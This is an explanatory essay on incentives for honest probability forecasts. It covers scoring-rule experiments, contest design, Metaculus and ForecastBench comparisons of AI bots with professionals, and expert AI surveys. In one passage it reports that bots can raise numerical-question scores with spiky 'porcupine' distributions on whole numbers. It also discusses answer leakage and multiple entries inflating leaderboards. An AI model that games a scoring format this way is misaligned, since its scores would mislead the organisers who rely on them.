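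Knowledge also takes work to acquire, and proper scoring rules differ in how strongly they reward that work. Haghtalab and colleagues mention recent research that looks for the proper rule with the strongest incentive to gather information. Suppose a forecaster believes 50% and could find out, with a few hours' work, whether the true chance is 90% or 10%. Under the $10 × (1 − Brier score) scheme, the work raises the expected payment from $7.50 to $9.10. Under a cruder proper rule, which pays $10 for any report on the right side of 50% and $5 for a report of exactly 50%, the work raises it from $5 to $9. If the forecaster needs to gain at least $2 to justify the work, only the cruder rule makes it worthwhile.

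Under the cruder rule, a forecaster who puts the chance at 80% gains nothing by finding out whether it is really 70% or 90%, because either answer leaves the report on the same side of 50%. Finding out would raise the average payment under the Brier scheme by ten cents. The fee-and-penalty contract resembles the cruder rule, because a study is worth paying for only if it might change which outcome the expert names.

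## Laboratory experiments on paying people for honest probabilities

The theory so far assumes that forecasters work out which report pays best and care only about their average payment. Economists test these assumptions by telling people the chance of some event, such as drawing a red ball from an urn, and then paying them to report it. The experimenters know the right answer, so they can count how often people give a different one.

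### Risk aversion and the binarized scoring rule

A risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payout. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening, and an organiser pays her $10 × (1 − Brier score). She values each payment at its square root, so an even chance of $10 or nothing is worth the same to her as a sure $2.50.

If she reports 80%, she receives $9.60 if the event happens and $3.60 if it does not. Reporting 70% changes these payments to $9.10 and $5.10. Her average payment falls from $8.40 to $8.30, but the average square root of her payment rises from 2.858 to 2.865, because the change adds $1.50 when the event does not happen, which is when she receives less. Her best report is about 74%. If she believed the probability was 20%, her best report would be about 26%. In both cases, her best report is closer than her belief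 to 50%, where she would receive $7.50 whatever happens.

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, remove this motive by making the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. The participant reports a probability, and the experimenter computes its squared error, as in the Brier score. A computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the participant wins the prize if the squared error is below that number. A squared error of 0.04 therefore gives a 96% chance of winning, and a squared error of 0.64 a 36% chance.

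Only two payments are possible, so anyone who prefers the larger one wants the highest chance of getting it, however cautious they are. An honest report gives that highest chance. For an urn that is red with a known chance of 80%, the rule works out as follows:

| Report that the urn is red | Chance of winning if it is red | Chance of winning if it is blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
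| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Franklin Allen proposed such a scheme for probabilities in 1987, and Hossain and Okui extended it to averages, medians and other quantities. A 1999 experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink gave some reason to doubt the approach, because paying people in lottery tickets made them behave less like risk-neutral people than paying them in money did.

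Hossain and Okui's working paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), reports their own test of the rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw the exact mix of colours in an urn of 100 balls and reported the chance of drawing a particular colour. After ten practice rounds, each made one paid report under the binarized rule and one under a Brier payment. The typical (root-mean-square) error was about 10 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13 under the Brier payment. More risk-averse students shifted their reports towards 50% under the Brier payment but not under the binarized rule.

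Each student had seen both rules, which might have hinted at what the experimenters were looking for. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, therefore compared 120 students in Melbourne on the first rule each one saw. For urns where the chance was not 50%, risk-averse students were off by an average of 15 points under the Brier payment and 9 under the binarized rule. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the rules for the other students. Erkal and colleagues also kept every report, whereas Hossain and Okui had dropped some of the most inaccurate ones.

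But under the binarized rule, the Melbourne students' reports were too close to 50% on average. The urns had 10, 25, 75 or 90 red balls out of 100, so honest reports would have been an average of 32.5 points away from 50%. The actual average was 25 points for risk-averse students, 23 for risk-neutral students and 21 for the seven students who liked risk. Risk aversion can't explain a pull towards the middle that affects all three groups.

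### What people do when they see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, examined this pull by changing what people knew about the payment. Their participants were undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn at random, and the screen showed the chance of red as a number out of ten. The participants reported this chance using a slider, then revised their report after seeing each of two balls drawn from the chosen urn.

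The prize was $8 under the binarized rule, and all participants read in the instructions that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning it. The full-information group also saw the chances of winning for each slider position and received feedback after every round. A second group had all this plus a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any belief and report. A third group was told only that honest reports gave the best chance of winning.

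Danz and colleagues counted an opening report as false if it differed at all from the chance on the screen:

| What participants knew about the payment | Participants | False reports, all urns | False reports when the chance was not 50% | Of all reports in the previous column's rounds, moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 60 | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Full information and a calculator | 59 | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
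| Only that honesty pays best | 60 | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| That honesty pays best, and a verbal description of the draw | 60 | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| That honesty pays best, with feedback: rounds 1 and 2 | 60 | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| The same group: rounds 9 and 10 | 60 | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

Showing people the incentives thus nearly doubled the rate of false reports. The working paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), had already reported error rates above 40% under transparent incentives. Only 15% of participants who saw those incentives told the truth every time, compared with half of those who knew only that honesty paid best. False reports in the full-information group missed by 17 points on average, too far to be just slips of the mouse. Even if reports within five points of the truth are counted as true, 40.6% of that group's reports on urns with probabilities other than 50%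 were false.

The numbers shown on the screen may explain the pull toward 50%. When the chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by five points if the urn is red and raises it by fifteen if it is blue. The gain looks larger, but it applies only a fifth of the time. One participant explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported, and a ten-point misreport lowered the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, worth eight cents.

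The calculator helps separate the possible causes. About 38% of the full-information group's false reports away from 50% would probably have occurred anyway, since people who knew nothing about the numbers made that many mistakes. The calculator removed roughly another quarter, which suggests that people had trouble combining the two chances. The remaining 37% came from some other response to the incentives, such as a wish to be covered in either case.

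The feedback group's results support only part of this account. These participants were at first as honest as the group without numbers, and misreported more as they saw what their reports had earned. But in the last two rounds, most of their false reports were too extreme rather than too cautious. On urns away from 50%, 27.5% of their reports had moved towards the nearer extreme and only 8.7% towards the middle.

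Danz and colleagues also tested the incentives without a forecasting task. They asked 162 people to choose from eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket. The pairs had the same winning chances as the reports from 0% to 100%. Each person chose twice, once knowing that the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting and once knowing that it had a 30% chance. At least 70% of people missed the best pair in the first case and at least 57% in the second, and they erred towards the middle about twice as often as towards the nearer extreme. Nobody had told them which pair was best, so the result shows how people judge the incentives without that guidance.

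Distorted reports can also mislead researchers who use them. In a 2007 study, Muriel Niederle and Vesterlund found that men were more confident than women of winning an addition contest, after allowing for their performance. When Danz and colleagues repeated the study without giving participants numbers on the incentives, men put their chance of coming first 15 points higher than women did. When participants were given the numbers, the gap was 4 points and no longer significant. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it involved only 142 people and the difference between the two gaps is 1.4 standard errors.

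### How far the results can be trusted, and how far they reach

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa reanalysed the Pittsburgh data for the Institute for Replication and confirmed the pull towards the centre (*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, 2025). Their work makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it doesn't show whether other people would behave the same way.

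An experiment in October 2025 was meant to find out. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a plan to ask 140 people at a conference for five predictions about the UK National Lottery, whose odds anyone can calculate. Half would see the details of the binarized rule, and everyone would also choose directly among lotteries. Only eight people took part, and the registry entry gives no result. A sample that small could hardly have confirmed or refuted the original finding.

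The best independent support therefore comes from two experiments with a different aim. The Melbourne students had a calculator for the payments, and their reports leaned towards 50% under the binarized rule. In Hossain and Okui's data, reports under that rule rose by only 0.92 percentage points for each one-point increase in the true chance, whereas honest reports would rise by one point. Neither experiment had a comparison group that wasn't given the payment numbers, so neither can show that knowing them caused reports to lean towards 50%.

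Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, offers another possible cause. In his experiments, reports depended on an uninformative default answer that the question's design suggested, even when the incentives were sound in theory and in practice. He finds the effect in the laboratory, in sports betting and in official surveys of expected inflation. Such a default might explain some of the false reports that remain when people know nothing about the numbers.

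The urn experiments mainly measure whether participants honestly report a probability they have just been given. A participant can copy 80% from the screen without any forecasting knowledge, so a payment rule that produces perfectly honest reports in these experiments could still produce worthless election forecasts.

The test is less clear when people have to form their own beliefs. After seeing a ball from the chosen urn, the Pittsburgh participants could have calculated the new chance of red exactly, but they reported that number only 6.9% of the time, excluding cases where the ball gave the answer away. A wrong report might misstate a correct belief or honestly state a mistaken one. Danz and colleagues could still compare groups, and where the correct answer was well away from 50% but not extreme, people with full information reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, against 2.9% for those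 without the numbers. The incentives seem to distort reports of beliefs that people have worked out for themselves, too.

### Payment, stakes and hedging

Payment may still be useful. Every group in Pittsburgh could win the same $8, including the group that reported most honestly. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones, including those by Gächter and Renner (2010) and by Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015). They also cite experiments in which proper rules did better than improper ones.

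More recent evidence from online participants is less favourable. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared simply asking people for a probability with the binarized rule and another incentive-compatible method. The paid methods took significantly more mental effort. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on a research blog, adds that the paid methods' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data.

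Raising payments may also fail to fix weak incentives. Larger payments make a misreport more expensive, but they also give a risk-averse person more reason to hedge. Suppose the forecaster who believes 80% starts with $100 and values her total wealth at its square root. Under the $10 Brier scheme, her best report is 79.5%. If the scheme pays up to $1,000, her best report falls to 74%. Under the binarized rule, raising the prize does not change the best report in theory.

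An outside interest in the event creates a larger problem. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2013) treats such stakes, and the hedging they allow, as separate sources of distortion. For example, suppose the forecaster judges only today's earnings, again by their square root, and will receive a $20 bonus from her employer if the event happens. She can then insure against missing the bonus by lowering her forecast, which earns her more if the event does not happen. Under the $10 Brier scheme, the bonus lowers her best report from 74% to 64%. A $200 bonus lowers it to 44%, so she reports that an event she considers very likely will probably not happen.

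The binarized rule does not help here. With a $10 prize and the $20 bonus, her best report is 56%, which is even further from her belief than her best report under the Brier scheme. The prize is worth less to her when she already has the bonus, so she cares more about winning it when the event does not happen. As Hossain and Okui acknowledge, Karni and Safra proved in 1995 that no scoring rule can correct for an unknown outside stake unless the organiser knows exactly how the forecaster values money.

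Experimenters can largely avoid the problem in the laboratory because participants have no prior stake in the colour of a ball. They can still create a stake by accident, for instance by paying participants for both a bet on red and a forecast of red. A common precaution, which Erkal and colleagues took, is to pay for only one decision, chosen at random, so that participants can't use the forecast to insure the bet.

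### Explaining the formula or asking for trust

An organiser who wants honest reports could therefore tell people that honesty gives them the best chance of winning, and withhold the payment details. In Pittsburgh, this produced more honest reports than giving people full information, even when they also had the calculator. Participants could ask for the payment details at the end of the session, but only one of the 60 did.

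The objection is that people then respond to the organiser's word rather than the incentive. They have to trust a claim they can't check, and they would have given the same reports under a formula that rewarded exaggeration if the organiser had made the same claim about it. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about such a "black-box" mechanism, since the point of an incentive is to drive people towards the truth. The claim also has to be accurate. It is accurate for the binarized rule if people care only about winning the prize, but it would mislead risk-averse people under a Brier payment.

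Keeping the incentives secret does not work for long if people see their results. False reports in the feedback group reached the level of the full-information group within four rounds. A compromise is to describe the procedure in words without listing the chances. This produced 24.5% false reports, not significantly more than when participants were told nothing about the procedure. Participants who are good at mathematics can then work out the incentives, although most of the others probably still trust what the organiser tells them.

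Danz and colleagues also suggest asking participants for less information. Participants could name the outcome they think most likely and receive a prize if they are right, or report only whether they put a chance above some threshold. To test a 30% threshold, an organiser could offer a choice between a prize if the event happens and a lottery with a 30% chance of the same prize. Someone who believes the event has an 80% chance would lose 50 percentage points of winning chance by choosing the lottery, compared with one point for reporting 70% instead of 80% under the binarized rule. This incentive is much stronger, but the organiser learns only that the person puts the chance above 30%.

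## Forecasting contests between people and AI systems

Outside the laboratory, organisers seldom pay each forecaster by a proper scoring rule. They usually run a contest, adding up each entrant's scores and rewarding those with the best totals. Even if the scores come from a strictly proper rule, entrants then want to beat each other rather than get the best expected score.

### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

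Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 65% chance of happening, and her only rival has already reported 90%. The only reward is a prize for the lower Brier score. If she reports 65%, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she expects 35% of the time. If she reports 91%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she expects 65% of the time. She therefore has an incentive to exaggerate, even though doing so worsens her expected Brier score from 0.228 to 0.295.

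In 2007 Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled two forecasters who each care partly about a proper score and partly about a bonus for coming first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) summarises their finding that the wish to rank first typically leads both forecasters to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Such a prize also helps forecasters who know only the base rate. On one question from the example in the theory section, the informed forecaster knows that the chance is 90%, and the base-rate forecaster can only say 50%. If both are honest, the base-rate forecaster wins 10% of the time. If she instead flips a coin to decide whether to report 0% or 100%, she beats an honest 90% half the time. The informed forecaster can defend himself only by exaggerating too. If he reports 100% and ties are settled at random, her chance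 of winning falls to 30%. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that neither can then do better by changing strategy alone. The prize therefore leads both to misreport, and the base-rate forecaster wins three times as often as she would if both were honest.

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, runs a yearly competition to predict an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which won prizes. Witkowski and colleagues point out that such strategies harm the organiser in two ways, because they distort the forecasts and forecasters spend effort on predicting each other.

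### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed formula for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities. Changing a report from 65% to 66% will therefore often leave the winner the same however the events turn out, and a forecaster who believes 65% then has no incentive to report it rather than 66%.

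Witkowski and colleagues' remedy, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), is to draw the winner by lottery, with each forecaster's chance of winning depending on the scores. With n forecasters and one question, everyone starts with a chance of 1/n. The organiser scores each report as 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. Each forecaster's chance then goes up or down by 1/n times the difference between her score and the average score of the others. The resulting chances are never negative and always add up to one, so the organiser can use them to draw a winner.

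In the opening example, the forecaster who honestly reports 65% has a 44% chance of winning the prize if the event happens and a 69% chance if it does not. Weighted by her own beliefs, her overall chance is 53.1%, compared with 49.7% if she reported 91%. Honest reporting gives her the better chance because her rival's score only adds or subtracts an amount she can't influence.

Simply dividing the prize chances in proportion to the scores would not make honest reporting the best strategy, because each forecaster's share would depend on the total of all the scores, which is larger under some outcomes than others. In the example, the forecaster who believes 65% would do best to report about 63.5%. The distortion is small here, but it always shifts reports towards the less likely outcome.

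The lottery often fails to pick the most accurate forecaster. On a single question with 100 entrants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning. The incentive to report honestly is also weak, because misreporting by ten points lowers that chance by only 0.01 percentage points. For two forecasters and one question, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other incentive-compatible contest picks the more accurate forecaster more often.

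A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The probability that the best forecaster wins approaches 1 as the number of questions grows. Over 100 questions, the informed forecaster would beat the base-rate forecaster about 95% of the time, but he would practically always win if the prize went to the best total Brier score. I-ELF also requires that learning about one event would not change anyone's forecast of another, which rules out many sets of political or economic questions.

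Some organisers may not mind exaggeration. Lichtendahl and colleagues showed in 2013 that, under one common model of what forecasters know, a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Honest forecasters all rely on the public information they share, so their average gives it too much weight. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts, which push the average away from 50%, beat simple averaging in practice and can use honest reports.

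### Why the favourite may hedge

Monroe and colleagues show that exaggerating forecasts can still help an entrant in a contest with many questions, though the strongest entrant may instead understate her confidence. Forecasters have long assumed that exaggeration stops helping in such contests because luck averages out.

Suppose a contest has 32 questions, and the favourite knows that one outcome of each question has a 70% chance. Her only rival reports 50% on every question. If she honestly reports 70%, she wins if the likelier outcome fails to occur on at most 12 questions, which has a probability of 87%. If she reports 60% instead, she still wins with up to 14 failures, and her probability of winning rises to 97%. Hedging worsens her expected Brier score by 0.01 per question but makes a disastrous total less likely. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team that slows the game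 down when it is ahead, while the team behind takes long shots.

When one forecaster knows the true chances and the others know only that each question is equally likely to resolve yes or no, there are provably cases where no approximately honest set of strategies is stable, however many questions the organiser adds. In one such case, a favourite who believes 90% does better by reporting 70% than by staying close to her belief. She may gain little by doing this, though, because a forecaster who honestly reported 90% on 32 questions would lose to a rival who always reports 50% only about once in 1,200 contests.

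Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which two contestants report probabilities close to their true beliefs. Each must believe she has a real chance of winning and be sufficiently unsure about the other's ability and about the outcomes. A very long contest can violate the first condition because the difference in skill becomes obvious. The researchers expect near-honesty in contests of moderate length, such as geopolitical tournaments, and in data-science contests whose rankings contain enough noise.

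### How Metaculus scores and pays

In 2021 Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen examined the main public forecasting platforms in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. They found that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper, and that Metaculus tournaments gave entrants reasons to withhold useful information from each other and to distort their probabilities in the hope of a top place.

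Metaculus now relies mainly on relative log scores. Its "head-to-head" score compares two forecasters. If the event happens, a forecaster's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability divided by their rival's, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. A forecaster who said 65% against a rival's 90% scores −33 if the event happens and +125 if it does not. The "peer score" compares a forecaster with everyone else who forecast the question, averaged over the time the question was open. A "spot" peer score uses only the forecasts standing at one moment. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so a forecaster with an average record scores 0.

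A forecaster who wants the highest expected peer score should report honestly because, as in the lottery, her rivals' forecasts affect her score only through an amount she can't change. But peer scores add up to zero across forecasters, which discourages sharing information. If she posts a useful document, her rivals' forecasts improve and her own score falls.

The way a contest pays out can further change forecasters' incentives. In the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, the platform's main contest for people, human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This is much closer to a proper payment than a single prize for first place. It isn't quite proper, because each entrant's share of the fixed pool depends on everyone's combined points, and because entrants with negative totals presumably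 receive nothing rather than paying in. At a dollar a point, a forecaster who always finishes with 20 points would earn $20. A gambler who finishes with either 110 or −90 points, at even odds, averages only 10 points but would earn $55 on average.

For the Cup that began in August 2026, Metaculus (2026) promises to add $2,500 to the $5,000 pool if the community's combined forecast beats that of a guest, Kiko Llaneras. This gives entrants a small shared reason to help one another.

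Metaculus ranks bots (automated forecasting programs) by the sum of their scores, not the average, to encourage them to answer more questions. In spring 2026, one bot's average score would have put it in the top five, but it came 41st because it had answered only 51 questions.

Evidence from professional forecasters suggests that rewards change effort. *Incentive-Driven Inattention* (Gaglianone and colleagues, 2022) studied economists who forecast Brazilian inflation and could revise their forecasts at any time. The economists paid more attention when an accuracy contest raised the value of a good forecast. Extra attention may well improve forecasts. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2020) found that the most accurate forecasters in a four-year geopolitical tournament made frequent, small revisions. That is a correlation, and skilled people may simply enjoy revising, but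 a contest that scores forecasts every day rewards the habit either way.

### The Metaculus Cup, and who wants to win it

On 5 September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the summer Metaculus Cup, the first time an AI system had won. Hundreds of entrants forecast outcomes such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Those who were closest to the right answer for longest earned the most points.

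None of the three winning systems earned any of the $5,000, because Metaculus (2026) lets bots enter the Cup but not collect its prizes. Bots can win money elsewhere. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) puts the total for developers at $175,000 a year, most of it from a $50,000 tournament held every four months.

Any prize a bot wins goes to its maker, so the incentive applies to the maker. The prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots begins with a fictional premise, that the model is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. The maker can respond to the contest by changing the instructions, buying better data or replacing the model. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the Cup, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. He beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15m.

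Start-ups have other reasons to do well. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, reports that their customers include hedge funds. Some makers also bet on their own forecasts, so they need accurate probabilities. But a maker who wants publicity may prefer a bot that sometimes comes first to one that reliably comes tenth, and a single prize creates the same temptation.

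The Cup also rewards persistence. In the spring 2026 Cup, a bot that Metaculus ran with its standard prompt ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, which puts it in the top 3%. But according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), it ranked only 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions. A program that keeps forecasting will outscore many people who would have beaten it if they had forecast more questions. Persistence can't explain a first place, since the winner also beat the persistent people, but it makes a high percentile less impressive.

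In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who has worked with the start-up Preseen, compares language models' recent tournament successes to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. He makes this comparison although he has abandoned his argument from a year earlier that the models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

### Bots against professionals

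Metaculus runs a stricter comparison. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters whom Metaculus had chosen for their track records answered 99 of them. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions the professionals had not seen and made the top ten a team. It then compared the two teams on the shared questions, using each team's median forecast for yes-or-no events.

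Metaculus chose the ten best of 173 bots using questions separate from the 99 shared ones in the comparison. Those ten owe part of their rank to luck, and if Metaculus had chosen them on the shared questions, that luck would have raised their scores in the comparison.

The head-to-head score translates into probabilities. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did, for example 41% against 50%. The table uses the Spring report and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

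| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Typical shortfall in the probability given to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.2% |
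| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6, inferred from the p-value | 0.3% |

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to luck on the questions, but the questions and the bots also changed over that period.

The remaining gap is harder to interpret. In spring the one-sided p-value was 0.247, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, the professionals would still lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time. In summer the two-sided p-value was 0.935. The summer gap is smaller but less precisely estimated, so the data are compatible with either team being ahead by about six points. If the true gap were 1.25 points and results varied as much as they did in spring, it would take around 800 questions for the expected lead to reach statistical significance.

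Individual results favour the professionals more clearly. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. But the professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' work. In spring, the bots did better than the professionals only on numerical questions, by 3.47 points. They did worse on yes-or-no questions, by 2.51 points, though both groups of questions are small.

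Some of a bot's gains on numerical questions may be unrelated to forecasting skill. Certain quantities, such as the number of aircraft delivered in a month, can only be whole numbers. A program can raise its score by putting all its probability on whole numbers and none in between, which a person drawing a curve on a screen can't easily do. Metaculus calls these spiky forecasts "porcupine" distributions and converts the affected questions to a different format when it finds them.

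Adding bots to a team improves its combined forecast only up to a point. In summer, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while that of the top ten scored −0.26. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. Averaging helps when forecasters make different mistakes, but weak bots add errors and the strong ones resemble each other. Of the ten best-placed outside developers who answered Metaculus's spring survey, nine used GPT-5.4 in producing the final forecast.

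### Parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench has "dataset" questions, which a program generates from statistical series such as share prices, and "market" questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The benchmark adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty because participants have not all answered the same questions.

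The leading system came from Cassi AI. The institute tested the hypothesis that this system was as accurate as the superforecasters, and the p-value was 0.41. The p-values for entries by xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. "Parity" therefore means that the institute did not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. Cassi's system was also the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

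The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the AI systems have been answering different questions, and the comparison depends on an adjustment for question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Published figures from different dates are also not comparable. *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis, calculates that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months although their adjusted score had not changed, because the reference point for converting the score into the index had moved.

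Market questions can reward copying, because the organisers show entrants the current market price. An entrant who repeats it will be well calibrated if the market is, and will appear to know as much as its traders collectively do. *The Copier Line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than they would have by copying the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

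Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a stake in the comparison, makes the same complaint in *Not So Fast*. It notes that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. It also objects that some market questions are easy to settle from databases, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The charge of copying doesn't apply to dataset questions, where the AI systems' lead is clearest. But the institute itself says that speed in looking up figures and working out base rates matters a great deal on those questions.

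### Many entries, related questions and leaked answers

A leaderboard can mislead even when every forecast on it is sincere. If 20 systems were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and their luck were independent, at least one would almost certainly rank above them. A company can also enter several versions of its system. Three entries by one company, Torchcast, topped ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists multiple attempts among the reasons an AI "win" might overstate ability.

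Related questions make the problem worse. Suppose ten questions in a contest all depend on who wins one election. A bot maker who knows nothing about the election could enter two bots, one reporting 95% on all ten questions and the other 5%. One of them would get a nearly perfect score on every question. Metaculus gives less weight to some related questions for this reason. This made little difference in spring 2026, when the same ten bots would have led without it.

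Tests on past events have a different weakness, because the answer may leak into them. Makers give a bot old data and ask it about an event that has since happened. They can repeat the test after each change to the bot, whereas people can't forget an outcome to practise on it again. But the bot may have seen the outcome in training, or a search may return an old page that somebody has updated since. Paleka and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that such leaks make many published results hard to trust, and that good results on a test set may not carry over to real forecasting.

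Even a perfect filter on dates would not stop a test on past questions from revealing some answers. Suppose a test built in 2026 uses only questions that are already settled, and one asks whether a certain law will pass by 2030. The answer must be yes, because if the law had not yet passed, the question would still be open and would not be in the test. A developer who tries 50 prompts on the same past questions will also tend to choose one whose score was helped by luck.

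Questions about future events avoid the problem of leaked answers. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. Before each match, each model searched for evidence, stated probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual $100 bet. Every match began after the models' training had ended, so no model could have memorised the result. The drawback is the small sample. In the earlier calculation, detecting a ten-point advantage took about 370 questions, more than three times the number of matches in the tournament.

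The Metaculus contests and ForecastBench also use questions whose answers aren't yet known, so leaked answers can't explain their results. Because the 2026 results compare bots with professionals of proven skill, they are good evidence that the best bots have some skill at forecasting events a few months ahead. They are weak evidence about which bot forecasts best, since in spring none of the top ten was clearly better than the others.

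It is also unclear how far AI systems' forecasting ability extends. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post that draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. One such question is how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. The experts still thought that AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at these questions. The Metaculus Cup lasts only four months, and Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks that people still have an edge on questions that take years to settle. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test his view.

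## Expert surveys on AI questions that resolve late or never

Questions in the Metaculus Cup resolve within four months, but many of the most important questions about AI, such as when machines will outperform people at most kinds of work, may stay open for decades.

A long delay before payment removes most of the incentive to report honestly. Suppose an organiser in 2026 promises to pay $100 × (1 − Brier score) for a forecast about 2050. Misreporting by 10 percentage points lowers the expected payment by $1. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in 24 years is worth about 31 cents today, and the respondent also has to trust that somebody will still be there to pay.

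Disputed definitions cause a different problem, because the parties may never agree on what happened. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because this would be hard to check for every occupation, the institute will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it has.

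If AI caused human extinction, no forecasters would be left to pay. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions that the panel has also forecast global catastrophes caused by AI. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2050. If she reports a probability q and people survive, she collects $100 × (1 − q²), which is highest when q is zero. If people die out, the payment is worthless to her. Her best report is therefore 0%, and it would still be 0% if she believed the chance was 90%.

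### What the surveys pay for

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) mostly pays people for taking part. It runs monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Experts get $166.67 per completed survey, superforecasters $83.33 and members of the public $8. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, so expert pay comes to roughly $230 an hour, or somewhat less if they also did research outside the survey.

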